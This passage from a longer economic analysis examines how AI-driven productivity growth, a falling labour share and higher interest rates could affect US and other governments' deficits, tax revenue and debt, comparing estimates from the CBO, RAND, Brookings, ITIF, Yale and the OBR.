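The CBO's February 2026 baseline assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in private non-farm businesses until 2036. By the committee's rule of thumb, this lowers the 2036 debt ratio by about 1.6 points. The Trump administration is far more hopeful about overall growth and expects 3.0% a year, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* from the American Enterprise Institute, a research institute in Washington. Swagel said in October that the CBO had found a rise in TFP growth, and that its next forecast, due early in 2027, would include updated views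 on AI and stronger growth. Ma also reports Swagel's warning that the extra growth would still be too little to stabilise the debt.

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington institute, doubts that AI caused the recent rise in US productivity growth. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) summarised his report in *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026). Output per hour grew by 2.4% a year after 2022, compared with 1.3% in 2013–19. Luck argues that firms kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic and later let the extra workers go, which raised output per hour without any new technology.

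Luck offers three pieces of evidence. First, slower growth in labour input is enough to account for the whole improvement, and investment grew more slowly than before, whereas it should have sped up if AI was spreading through the economy. Second, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of TFP, which corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, rose by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Third, the hoarding of workers during the pandemic helped to explain which industries had improved, while none of six measures of AI use did.

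This is good evidence that AI did not cause the pickup so far, but weak evidence about the next ten years, because few firms used AI heavily in the period Luck studied and the technology has advanced quickly since. If the CBO has mistaken a temporary recovery for a lasting one, deficits will be larger than it projects. Luck estimates that losing 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add about $300 billion to federal deficits over ten years, and that borrowing would be up to $2.2 trillion higher if the whole improvement faded.

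The growth economist Charles Jones also gives a historical reason for caution. American output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, even as major new technologies arrived. AI might likewise replace older sources of growth as they run out, in which case the forecast trend would already include much of its effect.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, notes that AI would have to raise productivity growth permanently to change the long-term outlook. If AI added one percentage point a year to productivity growth for ten years and then stopped, the economy would end up about 10% larger, so a debt of 120% of GDP would become about 109%. After that the ratio would climb again, because the primary deficit and the ageing population would remain.

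### Revenue and spending in a richer country

Faster growth does not change the deficit as a share of GDP if revenue and spending both grow at the same rate as the economy. The federal government collects 17.5% of GDP and spends 23.3%. If the economy were a tenth larger and those shares were the same, the deficit would still be 5.8% of GDP. Growth can improve the primary balance only if revenue grows faster than GDP or spending grows more slowly.

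In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimated how AI would affect US federal debt. They started from the Congressional Budget Office's long-term projection, in which federal debt reaches 175% of GDP in 2056, and added AI's effects on top of the small boost that the projection already assumes. In their simplest scenario, total factor productivity in private non-farm businesses grows by 1.6% a year instead of 1.1%, and everyone's income rises in proportion. GDP is then 5% higher than in the baseline after ten years, 10% after twenty and 16% after thirty.

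Debt in 2056 is about 136% of GDP, 39 points below the baseline. That removes roughly half of the CBO's projected rise but leaves debt far above today's 101%. About 30 of the 39 points come from spending growing more slowly than GDP. Another 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. The other 2 come from higher revenue as a share of GDP. Growth pushes people into higher tax brackets, but after three decades this raises revenue by only 0.14% of GDP.

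The 1990s are a more encouraging precedent for revenue. According to Brookings research described by Bove (2026) in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, the internet boom raised annual tax revenue by 2.2% of GDP, mostly through taxes on capital gains. The improvement faded within a decade.

Spending lags in the projections for several reasons, some in law and some in the CBO's methods:

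- Social Security, the federal pension, sets a new retiree's benefit according to wages but afterwards raises it only with prices. Someone ten years into retirement would have missed ten years of AI's extra wage growth. At 0.5% a year, that pension would be about 5% smaller relative to wages than it would have been without AI.
- The CBO's alternative scenarios leave spending on Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, unchanged for the first ten years. After that it grows with GDP per person.
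- Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, has fewer people to cover as incomes rise.
- Defence, research, transport and the other "discretionary" programmes that Congress funds each year rise only with inflation for the first decade. Dynan and colleagues let them grow with GDP later on, but they still fall from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

Dynan and colleagues call the improvement in public finances from faster growth "at least partly illusory". The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that future Congresses will let the government shrink relative to the economy, which past ones have not done. Relative to GDP, revenue, non-defence discretionary spending, and spending on benefits other than Social Security and the main health programmes have shown no trend for sixty years, and defence spending has shown none for thirty. As the country has grown richer, voters have generally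 wanted better roads, schools and benefits.

If Congress kept all non-interest spending at the same share of GDP as in the baseline, AI would lower debt in 2056 by about 9 points instead of 39. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the record of stable shares does not cover Social Security and the rule that ties existing pensions to prices is decades old. Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, still expects little relief from pensions over ten years, because benefits for new claimants follow average wages. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner goes further and argues that faster productivity growth would deepen the deficit by raising interest costs and the price of health care.

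### Who receives the extra income

In their other three scenarios, Dynan and colleagues varied who gains from AI and how many people lose work. They did not estimate how likely each one is. The table adds a variant of the last scenario, in which part of the gain goes to high earners' wages.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth (points a year) | Workers lost | Who receives the extra income | GDP in 2056 against baseline | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) |
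|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO baseline | none | none | n/a | n/a | 175 |
| Shared gains | 0.5 | none | everyone, in proportion | +16% | 136 |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 | none | richest fifth | +16% | 126 |
| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 | 2% | richest fifth | +16% | 126 |
| Capital wins | 1.0 | 6% | capital owners in the richest fifth | +35% | 126 |
| Capital wins, wages share the gain | 1.0 | 6% | richest fifth, through wages and capital | +35% | 81 |

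Inequality helps the budget in these projections because richer households pay tax at higher rates. The richest fifth pays 25.9% of its income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households. In the "unequal gains" scenario, the extra income makes up about 14% of GDP by 2056 (0.16 / 1.16), and taxing it at the higher rate raises another 0.7% of GDP that year. As this extra revenue grows from zero over thirty years, it lowers debt by about 11 percentage points of GDP. Dynan and colleagues estimate 10 points, partly because fewer people leave Medicaid when the gains go to the rich.

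In the scenario with job losses, the unemployment rate ends up one percentage point higher and the labour force participation rate one point lower, so about 3 million people are out of work at any time because of AI. The debt figure is the same because Dynan and colleagues assume that other workers make up the lost output, and they do not count the benefits that the 3 million would claim. If output fell instead, debt would fall by less.

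In the "capital wins" scenario, TFP growth rises by twice as much as with unequal gains, yet the debt ratio ends up the same because profits and investment income are taxed at lower rates than wages. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects only 15% of the extra income, compared with 25.9% if high earners received part of it as pay. By 2056 the extra income is about 26% of GDP, so the lower rate reduces revenue by 2.8% of GDP a year. Over thirty years this adds about 45 points to debt, leaving it at 126% of GDP instead of 81%.

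Debt falls below today's level only in the variant where wages share the gain, so reducing debt through growth would require both very fast growth and a tax system that can reach the proceeds. The 15% rate is a rough assumption, and each percentage point changes debt in 2056 by about 4 points. All these figures also include savings from spending that grows more slowly than GDP.

John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale reached a similar result over a shorter period. They modelled growth of 3.3% a year, the committee's threshold for stable debt, together with a falling labour share. In their model, federal revenue in 2030 was $216 billion higher, about a tenth of the deficit the CBO projects for that year, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

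### What AI does to interest rates

A technology that promises high returns tends to raise interest rates, because firms borrow to build data centres and power stations while households that expect to be richer save less. The CBO assumes that rates would rise by roughly as much as TFP growth, as do Dynan and colleagues. Under the debt rule, that rise would cancel most of the benefit of faster growth.

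A government gains from faster growth until its older bonds, which carry lower interest rates, fall due. If interest rates did not rise at all in the "shared gains" scenario, debt in 2056 would be another 12 percentage points lower, at about 124% of GDP. Nobody knows whether this assumption or that of rising rates is closer to the truth. Foreign investors might invest heavily in American AI and hold rates down, or a long boom in computing and energy might push them up further.

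Estimates of the extra annual interest bill in 2036 differ by a factor of four. Riedl cites studies by the IMF and the accountancy firm Ernst & Young that put the effect on interest rates in rich countries at 0.2 to 0.7 points. Taking 0.4 as the midpoint, Riedl estimates the extra bill at about $240 billion. The Brookings economists whose work Bove describes put it at around $60 billion. On the roughly $56 trillion of debt that the CBO projects for 2036, Riedl's figure equals a rise of 0.4 points in the average rate, and the Brookings figure a rise of 0.1 points. Riedl in effect applies the whole rise to all the debt, though much of it might still be at older rates.

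AI may already be raising interest rates. American long-term yields reached their highest level in 24 years this autumn, and Ma lists heavy borrowing by AI companies among the causes, along with the strong economy, oil prices and the government's own debt. In the CBO exercise published by the Senate Budget Committee, interest rates one point above the baseline add 47 points to debt in 2056, more than the 39 points that shared gains from AI would subtract. AI caused only part of the recent rise in yields, though, and some of it may reverse.

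Other countries could do worse than the United States. Research by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, suggests that AI could raise productivity as much in Britain as in the United States but only half as much in Italy and Japan, where fewer firms are likely to use it and the industries that benefit are smaller. Bond yields tend to move together across countries, so interest rates could rise even where growth increases less. If AI raised interest rates by 0.4 percentage points everywhere, and growth by 0.5 points in the United States but 0.25 points in Italy and Japan, the United States would gain about 0.1% of GDP a year under the debt rule. Italy, whose government owes 137% of GDP, would lose about 0.2%, and Japan, which owes over 200%, would lose about 0.3%. Higher tax revenue might make up for these losses, but only if spending lagged there too.

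### Why other estimates differ

The Brookings estimates, from *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), are the most optimistic estimates of the possible gain. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash modelled a broad rise in productivity, one that disrupts the labour market, one concentrated in health care, and all three together. The broad rise, which they call a once-in-a-generation shock, would cut the federal deficit from about 6% of GDP to about 2% by 2036, or by roughly $2.2 trillion a year.

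They then identified five ways in which AI could claw back more than half of that gain:

- Better medicine could add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036, all of them entitled to pensions and health care.
- Income could move from wages to profits, which are taxed less.
- Participation in the labour force could fall by 3%, leaving about 6 million fewer people in work.
- Higher interest rates could add the $60 billion a year already mentioned.
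- An arms race in AI could add more than $350 billion to defence spending over ten years.

Most of the fiscal damage must come from the shift in income and the loss of jobs. The total is more than half of $2.2 trillion, or at least $1.1 trillion a year. Interest and defence together account for perhaps $100 billion of this, and pensions and health care for 3 million more retirees account for less than $200 billion. The remaining $800 billion or so can only come from income shifting to forms that are taxed less and from people who stop paying tax and start claiming support. A government's gain from AI therefore depends heavily on wages and employment.

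In Harris and colleagues' model, the rate of GDP growth affects the deficit far more than anything else does. The committee calculates that a deficit of 2% of GDP would require growth of around 5% a year, so Harris and colleagues' broad shock is probably much larger than those other economists have considered.

Riedl assumes a boost like that of the late 1990s, with productivity growing one percentage point faster each year. This would raise revenue by $834 billion in 2036, or 1.8% of GDP. That is about what one would expect, since ten years of such growth would make the economy about 10% larger and the government collects nearly 18% of GDP.

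Riedl finds a large gain in revenue and Dynan and colleagues find hardly any, because Riedl measures revenue in dollars and they measure it as a share of GDP. Both describe the same effect. Faster growth raises revenue in dollars but leaves spending unchanged, so as a share of GDP, revenue stays the same and spending falls. This saves money only if Congress does not spend more as the country gets richer.

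Riedl estimates that better tax collection and a smaller federal workforce might bring the total to a little over $1 trillion a year. Support for displaced workers would cost about $250 billion of that, and higher interest rates about $240 billion. Lower borrowing would save a little interest, leaving around $600 billion, or about 14% of the $4.4 trillion deficit Riedl expects in 2036. Balancing the budget would take productivity growth of about 5.5% a year instead of 1.5%. Riedl adds that growth that fast would bring demands for a universal basic income costing more than $1 trillion.

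Some of the pessimism comes from the choice of baseline. Riedl's $4.4 trillion deficit assumes that Congress continues its present policies, whereas the CBO projects $3.1 trillion under current law. The same $600 billion would be nearly a fifth of the CBO's figure. Over thirty years, the choice of baseline matters as much as AI does. Auerbach and Gale estimate that extending temporary tax cuts and maintaining services would add 36 points to debt in 2056, almost exactly what shared gains from AI would remove.

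The same problem affects the estimates economists gave Reuters for *What AI windfall?* (2026). Two of them put American debt at roughly 120% of GDP in about ten years in their best cases. The CBO's central projection is also 120%, with very little help from AI, so the two economists evidently expected higher debt without AI. One of them, Idanna Appio of First Eagle Investment Management, thinks lower immigration will offset whatever AI adds to productivity. Smetters, the third economist, expects almost no effect on debt within a decade, partly because the government's wage costs would rise along with private pay.

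Filiz Unsal of the OECD estimated that, for rich countries as a group, an AI boom would leave debt at about 140% of GDP in 2036 instead of 150%. Debt today is around 110%. Her estimate depends on AI increasing employment, but she noted that wages were more likely to rise if employment did not, so governments would find it hard to get both more taxpayers and better-paid ones.

### If the growth does not come

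Kevin Khang, head of global economic research at the investment company Vanguard, gave Reuters the widest range of forecasts. Khang thinks AI will most likely lift American growth to an average of 3.0% a year until 2040, which would hold debt to about 120% of GDP by the late 2030s. If AI disappoints, Khang expects 180%. Part of the 60-point difference comes from the bad case also assuming that investors lose patience and demand higher interest rates.

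The IMF estimates that a 20% fall in US shares would add 2.4 percentage points to global debt-at-risk. This scenario is milder because it looks only three years ahead and measures the damage as a share of world GDP. Countries whose tax receipts depend on share prices, or whose debts fall due soon, would suffer more than average.

Higher debt can also raise interest rates, which in turn adds to debt. Swagel estimates that each one-point rise in the ratio of debt to GDP raises long-term interest rates by 0.015 percentage points. The 20-point rise that the CBO projects by 2036 would therefore add 0.3 points to rates. On a debt of 120% of GDP, that eventually costs nearly 0.4% of GDP a year. A government that waits for AI to stabilise its debt pays this cost in the meantime. Christian Keller, head of economics research at the bank Barclays, told Reuters that in a recession investors might become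 nervous about the public finances before the AI boom arrived.

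## What happens to tax revenue when income moves from wages to profits

Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits, so a falling labour share reduces their revenue relative to GDP even if the economy does not shrink. When Dynan and colleagues assumed that AI's gains would go to owners of capital, the extra income brought in far less tax than it would have as wages.

### Why governments collect more from wages than from profits

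Payroll taxes apply only to pay, and governments usually set higher top rates on pay than on company profits or investment gains. The table shows the main rates in 2026. The American rates on income, profits and gains come from Axios. Each EU member sets its own rates, so the table uses Germany to represent the EU.

| | Top income tax rate on pay | Payroll taxes, worker and employer together | Company profits | Top rate on capital gains from shares |
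|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | 37% | 15.3% up to $184,500, then 2.9% to 3.8% | 21% | 23.8% |
| United Kingdom (April 2026) | 45% | 23% on most pay, 17% on higher pay | 25% | 24% |
| Germany | 45% | a little over 40%, up to a ceiling | about 30% | about 26% |

Company tax rates vary widely within the EU. Hungary charges 9% and Ireland 12.5% on most trading profits, though large multinational groups face a minimum rate of 15%.

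At these rates, federal revenue hardly changes when an ordinary American worker's wages become profit. A single person earning $50,000 owes about $3,800 in federal income tax, and the worker and employer together pay $7,650 in payroll tax, for a total of about 21% of what the job costs the employer. If software replaced the worker and the employer kept the whole saving as profit, company tax at 21% would bring in almost the same amount. On a salary of $250,000, the taxes come to about $82,000, or 31% of the cost of the job, while company tax on the saving would bring in only about $56,000. The federal government therefore stands to lose much more revenue if AI replaces highly paid workers such as lawyers than if it replaces clerks.

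Shareholders owe a second tax on the profit that remains after corporate tax. If a company paid all of it out at once to a shareholder in the top bracket, the two taxes together would take 39.8% of the original profit. That is almost the same as the 40.2% that the government takes from the last dollar an employer spends on a top earner.

In practice, the government collects much of the second tax late or never. Companies can keep their profits, which tends to raise their share prices, and the owners pay capital gains tax only when they sell. Under American law, if an owner dies before selling, the gain up to that point is never subject to income tax. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments hold a lot of capital and pay little or no tax on the returns. Even when the government does collect the tax, it has had to borrow in the meantime.

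The immediate write-offs that American law now allows weaken company tax. A company that buys servers for $100 cuts its tax bill by $21 at once. If the servers earn $105 over the next year and are then worthless, the company pays $22.05 in tax on those earnings. The Treasury has in effect put in $21 and got back $22.05, a return of 5%. If the government borrows at 5%, it has gained nothing. Company tax with full write-offs therefore raises money only from investments that earn more than the government's cost of borrowing. A dominant AI company with very high returns would pay a lot, but a data-centre owner with ordinary returns might pay nothing in the long run.

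### How much of the US budget depends on wages

Estimates of the share of federal revenue that comes from work range from two-thirds to 84%. The 84% figure, from Price and Suresh's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2026), a report from the research institute RAND, is the share of 2024 revenue that came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes combined. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* describes the same 84% as tax on workers.

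That description goes too far, because individual income tax also falls on dividends, interest, capital gains and the profits of partnerships. Individual income tax accounts for about 49% of federal revenue, according to Global Government Forum's *AI's displacement of workers necessitates 'ambitious fiscal innovation', says US think tank* (2026), which leaves about 35% for payroll taxes. Brookings' *Future tax policy* puts the share from labour at three-quarters, using 2023 data. RAND's own later brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), puts it at two-thirds.

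The estimates differ mainly in how much income tax they count as tax on wages. The 84% figure includes all of it. Payroll taxes are 35% of revenue, so an estimate of three-quarters implies that about four-fifths of income tax comes from wages, and an estimate of two-thirds implies that about two-thirds does.

A ministry estimating the revenue it would lose if wages fell should use one of the lower figures, because tax on dividends and capital gains would probably rise as profits did. If labour income fell by a tenth, evenly across workers, the loss would be about 6.7% of federal revenue, or 1.2% of GDP, based on the two-thirds figure. Based on the 84% figure, it would be 1.5% of GDP.

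Britain's revenue depends less directly on wages, since income tax and National Insurance bring in only about two-fifths of it. VAT, which has no federal equivalent in the United States, raises much of the rest, and people still pay it when they live on benefits, pensions or dividends.

Transformer also estimates that unemployment of 20% could cut revenue from employment by around a fifth. The estimate would be right if the people who lost their jobs had earned average pay and their wages had vanished. If the wages turned into profits, the government would recover part of the loss.

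### Calculating the loss

Suppose a government collects one average rate of tax on labour income and a lower one on all other income. Labour income is GDP multiplied by the labour share, and everything else is GDP multiplied by one minus the labour share. Adding the tax on each and rearranging gives:

revenue = GDP × [capital rate + (labour rate − capital rate) × labour share]

If labour income is taxed at 30% and capital income at 15%, a labour share of 57% yields revenue of 23.55 for every 100 of GDP. If the labour share falls to 52%, revenue falls to 22.8. GDP would then have to grow by about 3.3% (23.55 / 22.8 ≈ 1.033) to bring in as much revenue as before.

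The revenue a government loses when labour's share of GDP falls by one point depends only on the gap between the two tax rates. Here the gap is 15 percentage points, so each point of labour share lost reduces revenue by 0.15% of GDP. A country that taxed both kinds of income equally would lose no revenue.

Faster growth raises revenue and GDP in the same proportion, so it cannot restore revenue as a share of GDP. Only a higher labour share or different tax rates could do that.

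The formula leaves out two effects that could be large. It takes GDP as given, though GDP might fall if displaced workers spent less or if AI drove prices down. It also uses average tax rates, so it understates the lost revenue if AI replaces mainly well-paid people.

### Whether workers find new jobs and what AI costs

Price and Suresh address both problems. They ask whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether the owners of AI charge monopoly prices or sell it for roughly what it costs to run. The answers combine into four scenarios, which they apply to a transition in which AI displaces 10% of the workforce and to a hypothetical economy in which it replaces all human labour.

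An illustrative example, separate from RAND's simulations, shows why both questions matter. Suppose a client pays $265,000 for one lawyer's work, which covers the lawyer's $250,000 salary and the employer's payroll tax. The job brings in $82,000 of federal tax. AI then does the work with $15,000 of computing. The table shows what the government collects afterwards from the lawyer and the AI company if the company pays 21% tax on its profit and shareholders pay no further tax.

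| | Lawyer finds a similar job | Lawyer finds no job |
|---|---|---|
| AI company still charges $265,000 | $134,500 | $52,500 |
| AI company charges $15,000 | $82,000 | $0 |

If the AI company charges monopoly prices and the worker finds no new job, the wages become profit and the government loses about a third of the tax. If the company charges only enough to cover its costs, the client saves the $250,000 and there are no wages or profits left to tax.

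In their simulations, Price and Suresh find that federal revenue is highly vulnerable and that taxes on higher company profits would not make up for the lost taxes on labour. With monopoly prices, most of the displaced workers' pay would become business profit, but the government would have to roughly double company tax rates to collect as much tax from that profit as it did from the pay. In the lawyer's case, a rate of about 33% would be enough. Doubling the rate from 21% to 42% would bring it near the 40% that the government collects on the last dollar of top pay. Doubling would also make sense if companies now pay well under 21% in practice.

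More surprisingly, Price and Suresh find that the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession even if displaced workers found new jobs at similar pay. Much of the damage would probably come from time spent between jobs. If AI displaced 10% of workers in one year and each took six months to find work, labour taxes would fall by about 5% that year, and federal revenue by about 0.6% of GDP. Unemployment benefits would add to the cost. Households without a wage would also spend less, which Price and Suresh expect to reduce business income and state revenue.

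The speed of displacement therefore matters as much as its scale. Wenger estimates that AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, which is at most 1% a year. On the same assumption about job searches, this slower displacement would cost less than 0.1% of GDP a year. Wenger expects it to hit lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hardest, so the actual cost would be somewhat higher. But displacement this slow would not reduce tax revenue the way a recession does, provided the workers found similar jobs.

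Full displacement would reduce revenue far more. With a labour share of zero, all income would be taxed at the capital rate, so revenue would fall from 23.55 to 15 per 100 of GDP, a loss of more than a third. Revenue would reach even that level only if AI's owners earned large profits and paid tax on them. If they sold AI at cost, the government would have few wages or profits to tax.

### When AI makes goods and services cheaper

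Cheap AI could shrink the tax base well beyond the AI industry. Price and Suresh warn that if highly capable AI were widely available at about the cost of running it, many firms would face competitors operating on little or no profit margin. Prices would fall, and the dollar value of GDP and federal revenue could fall too, even if the country produced as much as before.

Falling prices would also make existing debt harder to carry, since governments owe fixed sums of money. The country in the first worked example, with debt of 100% of GDP and an interest rate of 4%, needed a primary surplus of only 0.48% of GDP. If real output grew by 2% a year while prices fell by 2%, cash GDP would hardly grow, and the surplus would have to be about 4%. Interest rates would probably fall too, but the average rate on existing debt would fall more slowly. Some spending would not fall with prices either. American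 law, for example, does not cut Social Security pensions when prices drop.

Central banks would try to prevent this. If the Federal Reserve kept overall inflation at its 2% target, the prices of other things would have to rise faster while AI services became cheaper. People who saved money on legal advice would spend it on something else, and whoever produced it would pay tax. This makes AI sold at cost much less dangerous for revenue as long as people can do work that AI cannot. In RAND's full-displacement case, AI would do the new work as well, so the savings would not create taxable wages anywhere. Price and Suresh recommend supporting demand with monetary or fiscal tools if prices fall broadly, but doing so cautiously because fiscal support could add to the debt.

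*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues and published by the Windfall Trust, simulates an average OECD member under six scenarios. Over ten years, total tax revenue is roughly flat in the most favourable scenario and up to 15% lower in the least favourable. The net loss reaches 28% when the cost of modest support for displaced workers is included. In the model, losses come from the shift from wages to profits, from profits that go to foreign companies, and from benefits that reach people as cheaper or free services, which bring in no tax.

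If tax revenue over ten years were 15% lower in total and the shortfall grew steadily from zero, revenue in the tenth year would be nearly 30% lower. Ieong and colleagues don't offer these results as predictions, and they let readers change the assumptions in an interactive simulator. They expect some countries' tax systems to be fairly resilient.

Brookings' *Future tax policy* describes a more distant possibility in which large profits would also go untaxed. In the first stage, AI gradually displaces workers, but people still buy most of what the economy produces. In a possible second stage, AI systems run AI companies and reinvest most of the surplus in data centres and power plants. Companies that deducted all this investment from their profits might report little taxable income for many years, so GDP could grow very fast while the government collected hardly any of it. Brookings presents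 this as a hypothetical test of the tax system. The write-offs already in American law would have the same effect on a smaller scale.

### Revenue in dollars and revenue as a share of GDP

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argues that this worry is overdone. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* calculates how far the labour share would have to fall before federal tax revenue fell below the previous year's level. It starts with a labour share of 57%, the 2023 figure, and revenue of about $4.7 trillion. A year of normal growth would raise revenue to $4.9 trillion, and the labour share would have to fall to about 52% in a single year to cancel that rise.

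Even then, the next year's growth would restore revenue to its old level unless the labour share fell again. To hold revenue below its starting level for ten years, the labour share would have to fall to about 47% in the second year and 21% by the tenth. ITIF considers this close to impossible. From the 1950s to 2023, the American labour share stayed mostly between 57% and 64%, and it fell by an average of only 0.1 percentage points a year.

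ITIF's method overstates the revenue lost for each point that the labour share falls, so correcting it would strengthen ITIF's case. It taxes labour at 17% but counts no extra tax on the profits that replace wages. If the government collected 10% of those profits, the labour share would have to fall by about ten points in a year, rather than five, to cancel the growth in revenue.

But a budget can deteriorate badly while revenue in dollars keeps rising, because the government has to pay higher prices, salaries and pensions each year. ITIF's figures imply that cash GDP grows by about 4.5% a year, and roughly half of that is inflation. The next table applies the earlier formula, with tax rates of 30% and 15%, to a five-point fall in the labour share in a year when cash GDP grows by 4.5% and prices rise by 2%. It assumes that spending stays at 25% of GDP.

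| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in dollars | 23.55 | 23.83 | up 1.2% |
| Revenue after inflation | 23.55 | 23.36 | down 0.8% |
| Revenue as a share of GDP | 23.55% | 22.80% | down 3.2% |
| Primary deficit as a share of GDP | 1.45% | 2.20% | up 0.75 points |

RAND and ITIF therefore disagree partly over whether to measure in dollars or as a share of GDP, as Riedl and Dynan and colleagues did. ITIF shows that revenue in dollars is unlikely to fall, but the debt rule depends on the primary balance as a share of GDP. In ITIF's model, a labour share of 40% after ten years would reduce revenue by about 2.9% of GDP, which is more than this year's US primary deficit. Dollar revenue would still be almost 30% higher than at the start, so by ITIF's test the tax base would not have eroded.

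They also disagree about jobs, which better accounting cannot settle. ITIF expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as workers did after earlier waves of automation. The long stability of the labour share is good evidence that this usually happens, but weaker evidence that it would happen with a technology that might spread much faster or do the new jobs too.

Tax revenue can fall as a share of GDP while rising in dollars. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. If wages are taxed at 30% and profits at 15%, revenue falls from 24% to 21.75% of GDP, but a single year of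 that growth would more than replace the lost dollars.

That government would collect far more money than before, and it could afford to support the unemployed if it let other spending grow more slowly than the economy. A large fall in the labour share with little extra growth would be harder on a budget. Korinek and colleagues link the fall in the labour share to growth, because in their model the AI that displaces workers also raises productivity. Their modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment.

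### The Yale estimates

The Budget Lab at Yale models growth and the change in the labour share together. Its rapid scenario produced the $216 billion gain in federal revenue for 2030 mentioned earlier, while slow growth hardly changed revenue.

By a rough calculation, if GDP grew 3.3% a year from 2027 instead of the CBO's 1.8%, it would be about 6% larger in 2030. Federal revenue, at its usual 17.5% of GDP, would be nearly $400 billion higher. The Lab's estimate of the gain is a little over half of that. Most of the difference probably comes from income moving from wages to forms that the government taxes less, although the Lab's starting date and other assumptions may account for some of it. John Iselin of the Lab told Axios that without changes to capital taxation the government "will be leaving a lot of revenue on the table".

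An earlier Yale report, described in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026), assumed that productivity growth would rise to 2.5% a year, the median forecast in a survey of economists. That was enough to slow the rise in the debt ratio and eventually reverse it if federal spending held steady. The report then added the cost of supporting displaced workers, at either $5,500 a person, the amount the government spends on each unemployed worker, or $42,400, the amount it spends on each retiree. In both cases debt was lower than it would have been without AI, but it did not stay at today's level.

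### A British test

In July 2026 the OBR estimated how much tax revenue Britain would lose if wages and salaries fell from 40% of GDP in 2030–31 to 20% in 2075–76, with GDP the same as in its baseline. Tax would fall from 38% of GDP to under 35%, a loss of nearly 4 percentage points. The OBR calculated average effective tax rates of 46% on wages and 27% on profits. Multiplying that 19-point gap by the 20-point fall in the wage share gives the same result, a loss of 3.8% of GDP.

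The revenue loss is about as large as the permanent budget improvement of 3.8% of GDP that the OBR says Britain needs to hold down its debt, and would add to that amount. However, it would build up slowly, at less than 0.1% of GDP a year.

The 46% rate is probably too high for this purpose. The OBR counts all income tax and National Insurance as tax on wages, so it divides revenue of about 18.5% of GDP by wages of 40% of GDP. But some of that income tax comes from pensions, savings, dividends and the self-employed, and would not fall in proportion to wages. Leaving out self-assessed income tax, which will raise about 2.5% of GDP by 2031–32, would cut the rate on wages to about 40%. The gap between the rates on wages and profits would narrow to about 13 points, and the loss would be about 2.6% of GDP. Counting tax on dividends as tax on profits would narrow the gap further. The 84% figure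 for the United States has the same problem.

British tax receipts would also grow. With real growth averaging about 1.5% a year, the economy would nearly double over those 45 years, and receipts after inflation would still end up about 75% higher. If AI added 0.2 percentage points a year to growth throughout the period, GDP would end up about 9% larger than in the baseline, and receipts would be within 2% of what they would have been without the fall in the wage share. The OBR expects a boost of that size only over the next decade. If it lasted only ten years, it would make up about a fifth of the loss.

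The OBR puts its scenario at the upper end of those in the economic literature. Its baseline keeps the wage share constant. The broader British labour share has stayed at around 55% of GDP since the mid-1980s, through the arrival of computers and the internet. The OBR estimates that over the next ten years AI could substitute for about 10% of the British workforce and make another 30% more productive.

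The labour share may not stay stable even when AI helps workers do more, because AI can raise the return on capital as well as wages. The OBR, drawing on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, expects the share to depend on how much work AI takes over, how much it assists, and how many new tasks it creates for people. New tasks that need a lot of labour would push the share back up. Drozd and Tavares, whom the OBR cites, suggest that AI could break the historical pattern because earlier technologies mostly automated work that was already heavily mechanised.

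The scenario also assumes that existing taxes would apply to all the additional profit at today's rates. The loss would be larger if some of that profit arose offshore or in parts of the economy that are hard to tax. New taxes could make it smaller, and so could a change in who earns the remaining wages. Britain taxes high earners at higher rates, so if AI concentrated pay among fewer people, the average tax rate on wages would rise and offset part of the revenue lost from the fall in the wage share.

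## What AI does to the cost of public services

A government can manage with a smaller tax base if the services it pays for become cheaper. AI could make them cheaper by taking over paperwork in hospitals, schools and tax offices. It could also make them more expensive if it raises wages in other jobs, because most of the cost of public services is staff pay, which depends on what staff could earn elsewhere.

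### The Baumol effect

Suppose a factory worker and a nurse each earn £200 a day. The factory worker makes 10 lamps and the nurse treats 10 patients, so a lamp and a treatment each cost £20 in labour. New machines then let the factory worker make 20 lamps a day, and competition between employers doubles factory pay to £400. A lamp still costs £20. The hospital has to pay £400 too or lose its nurses to the factory, but a nurse still treats 10 patients a day, so a treatment now costs £40. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who argued in 1967 that city budgets would keep rising because teaching and hospital care had little room to become more productive.

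Whether the effect strains a budget depends on how much care people want. Suppose 20 of every 100 workers are nurses and the rest make lamps. After the new machines double everyone's pay, nurses' pay is still 20% of national income, so the same tax rate pays for the same number of treatments. But if people want treatments to grow as fast as lamp production, a third of all workers must be nurses and the tax rate must rise to 33%.

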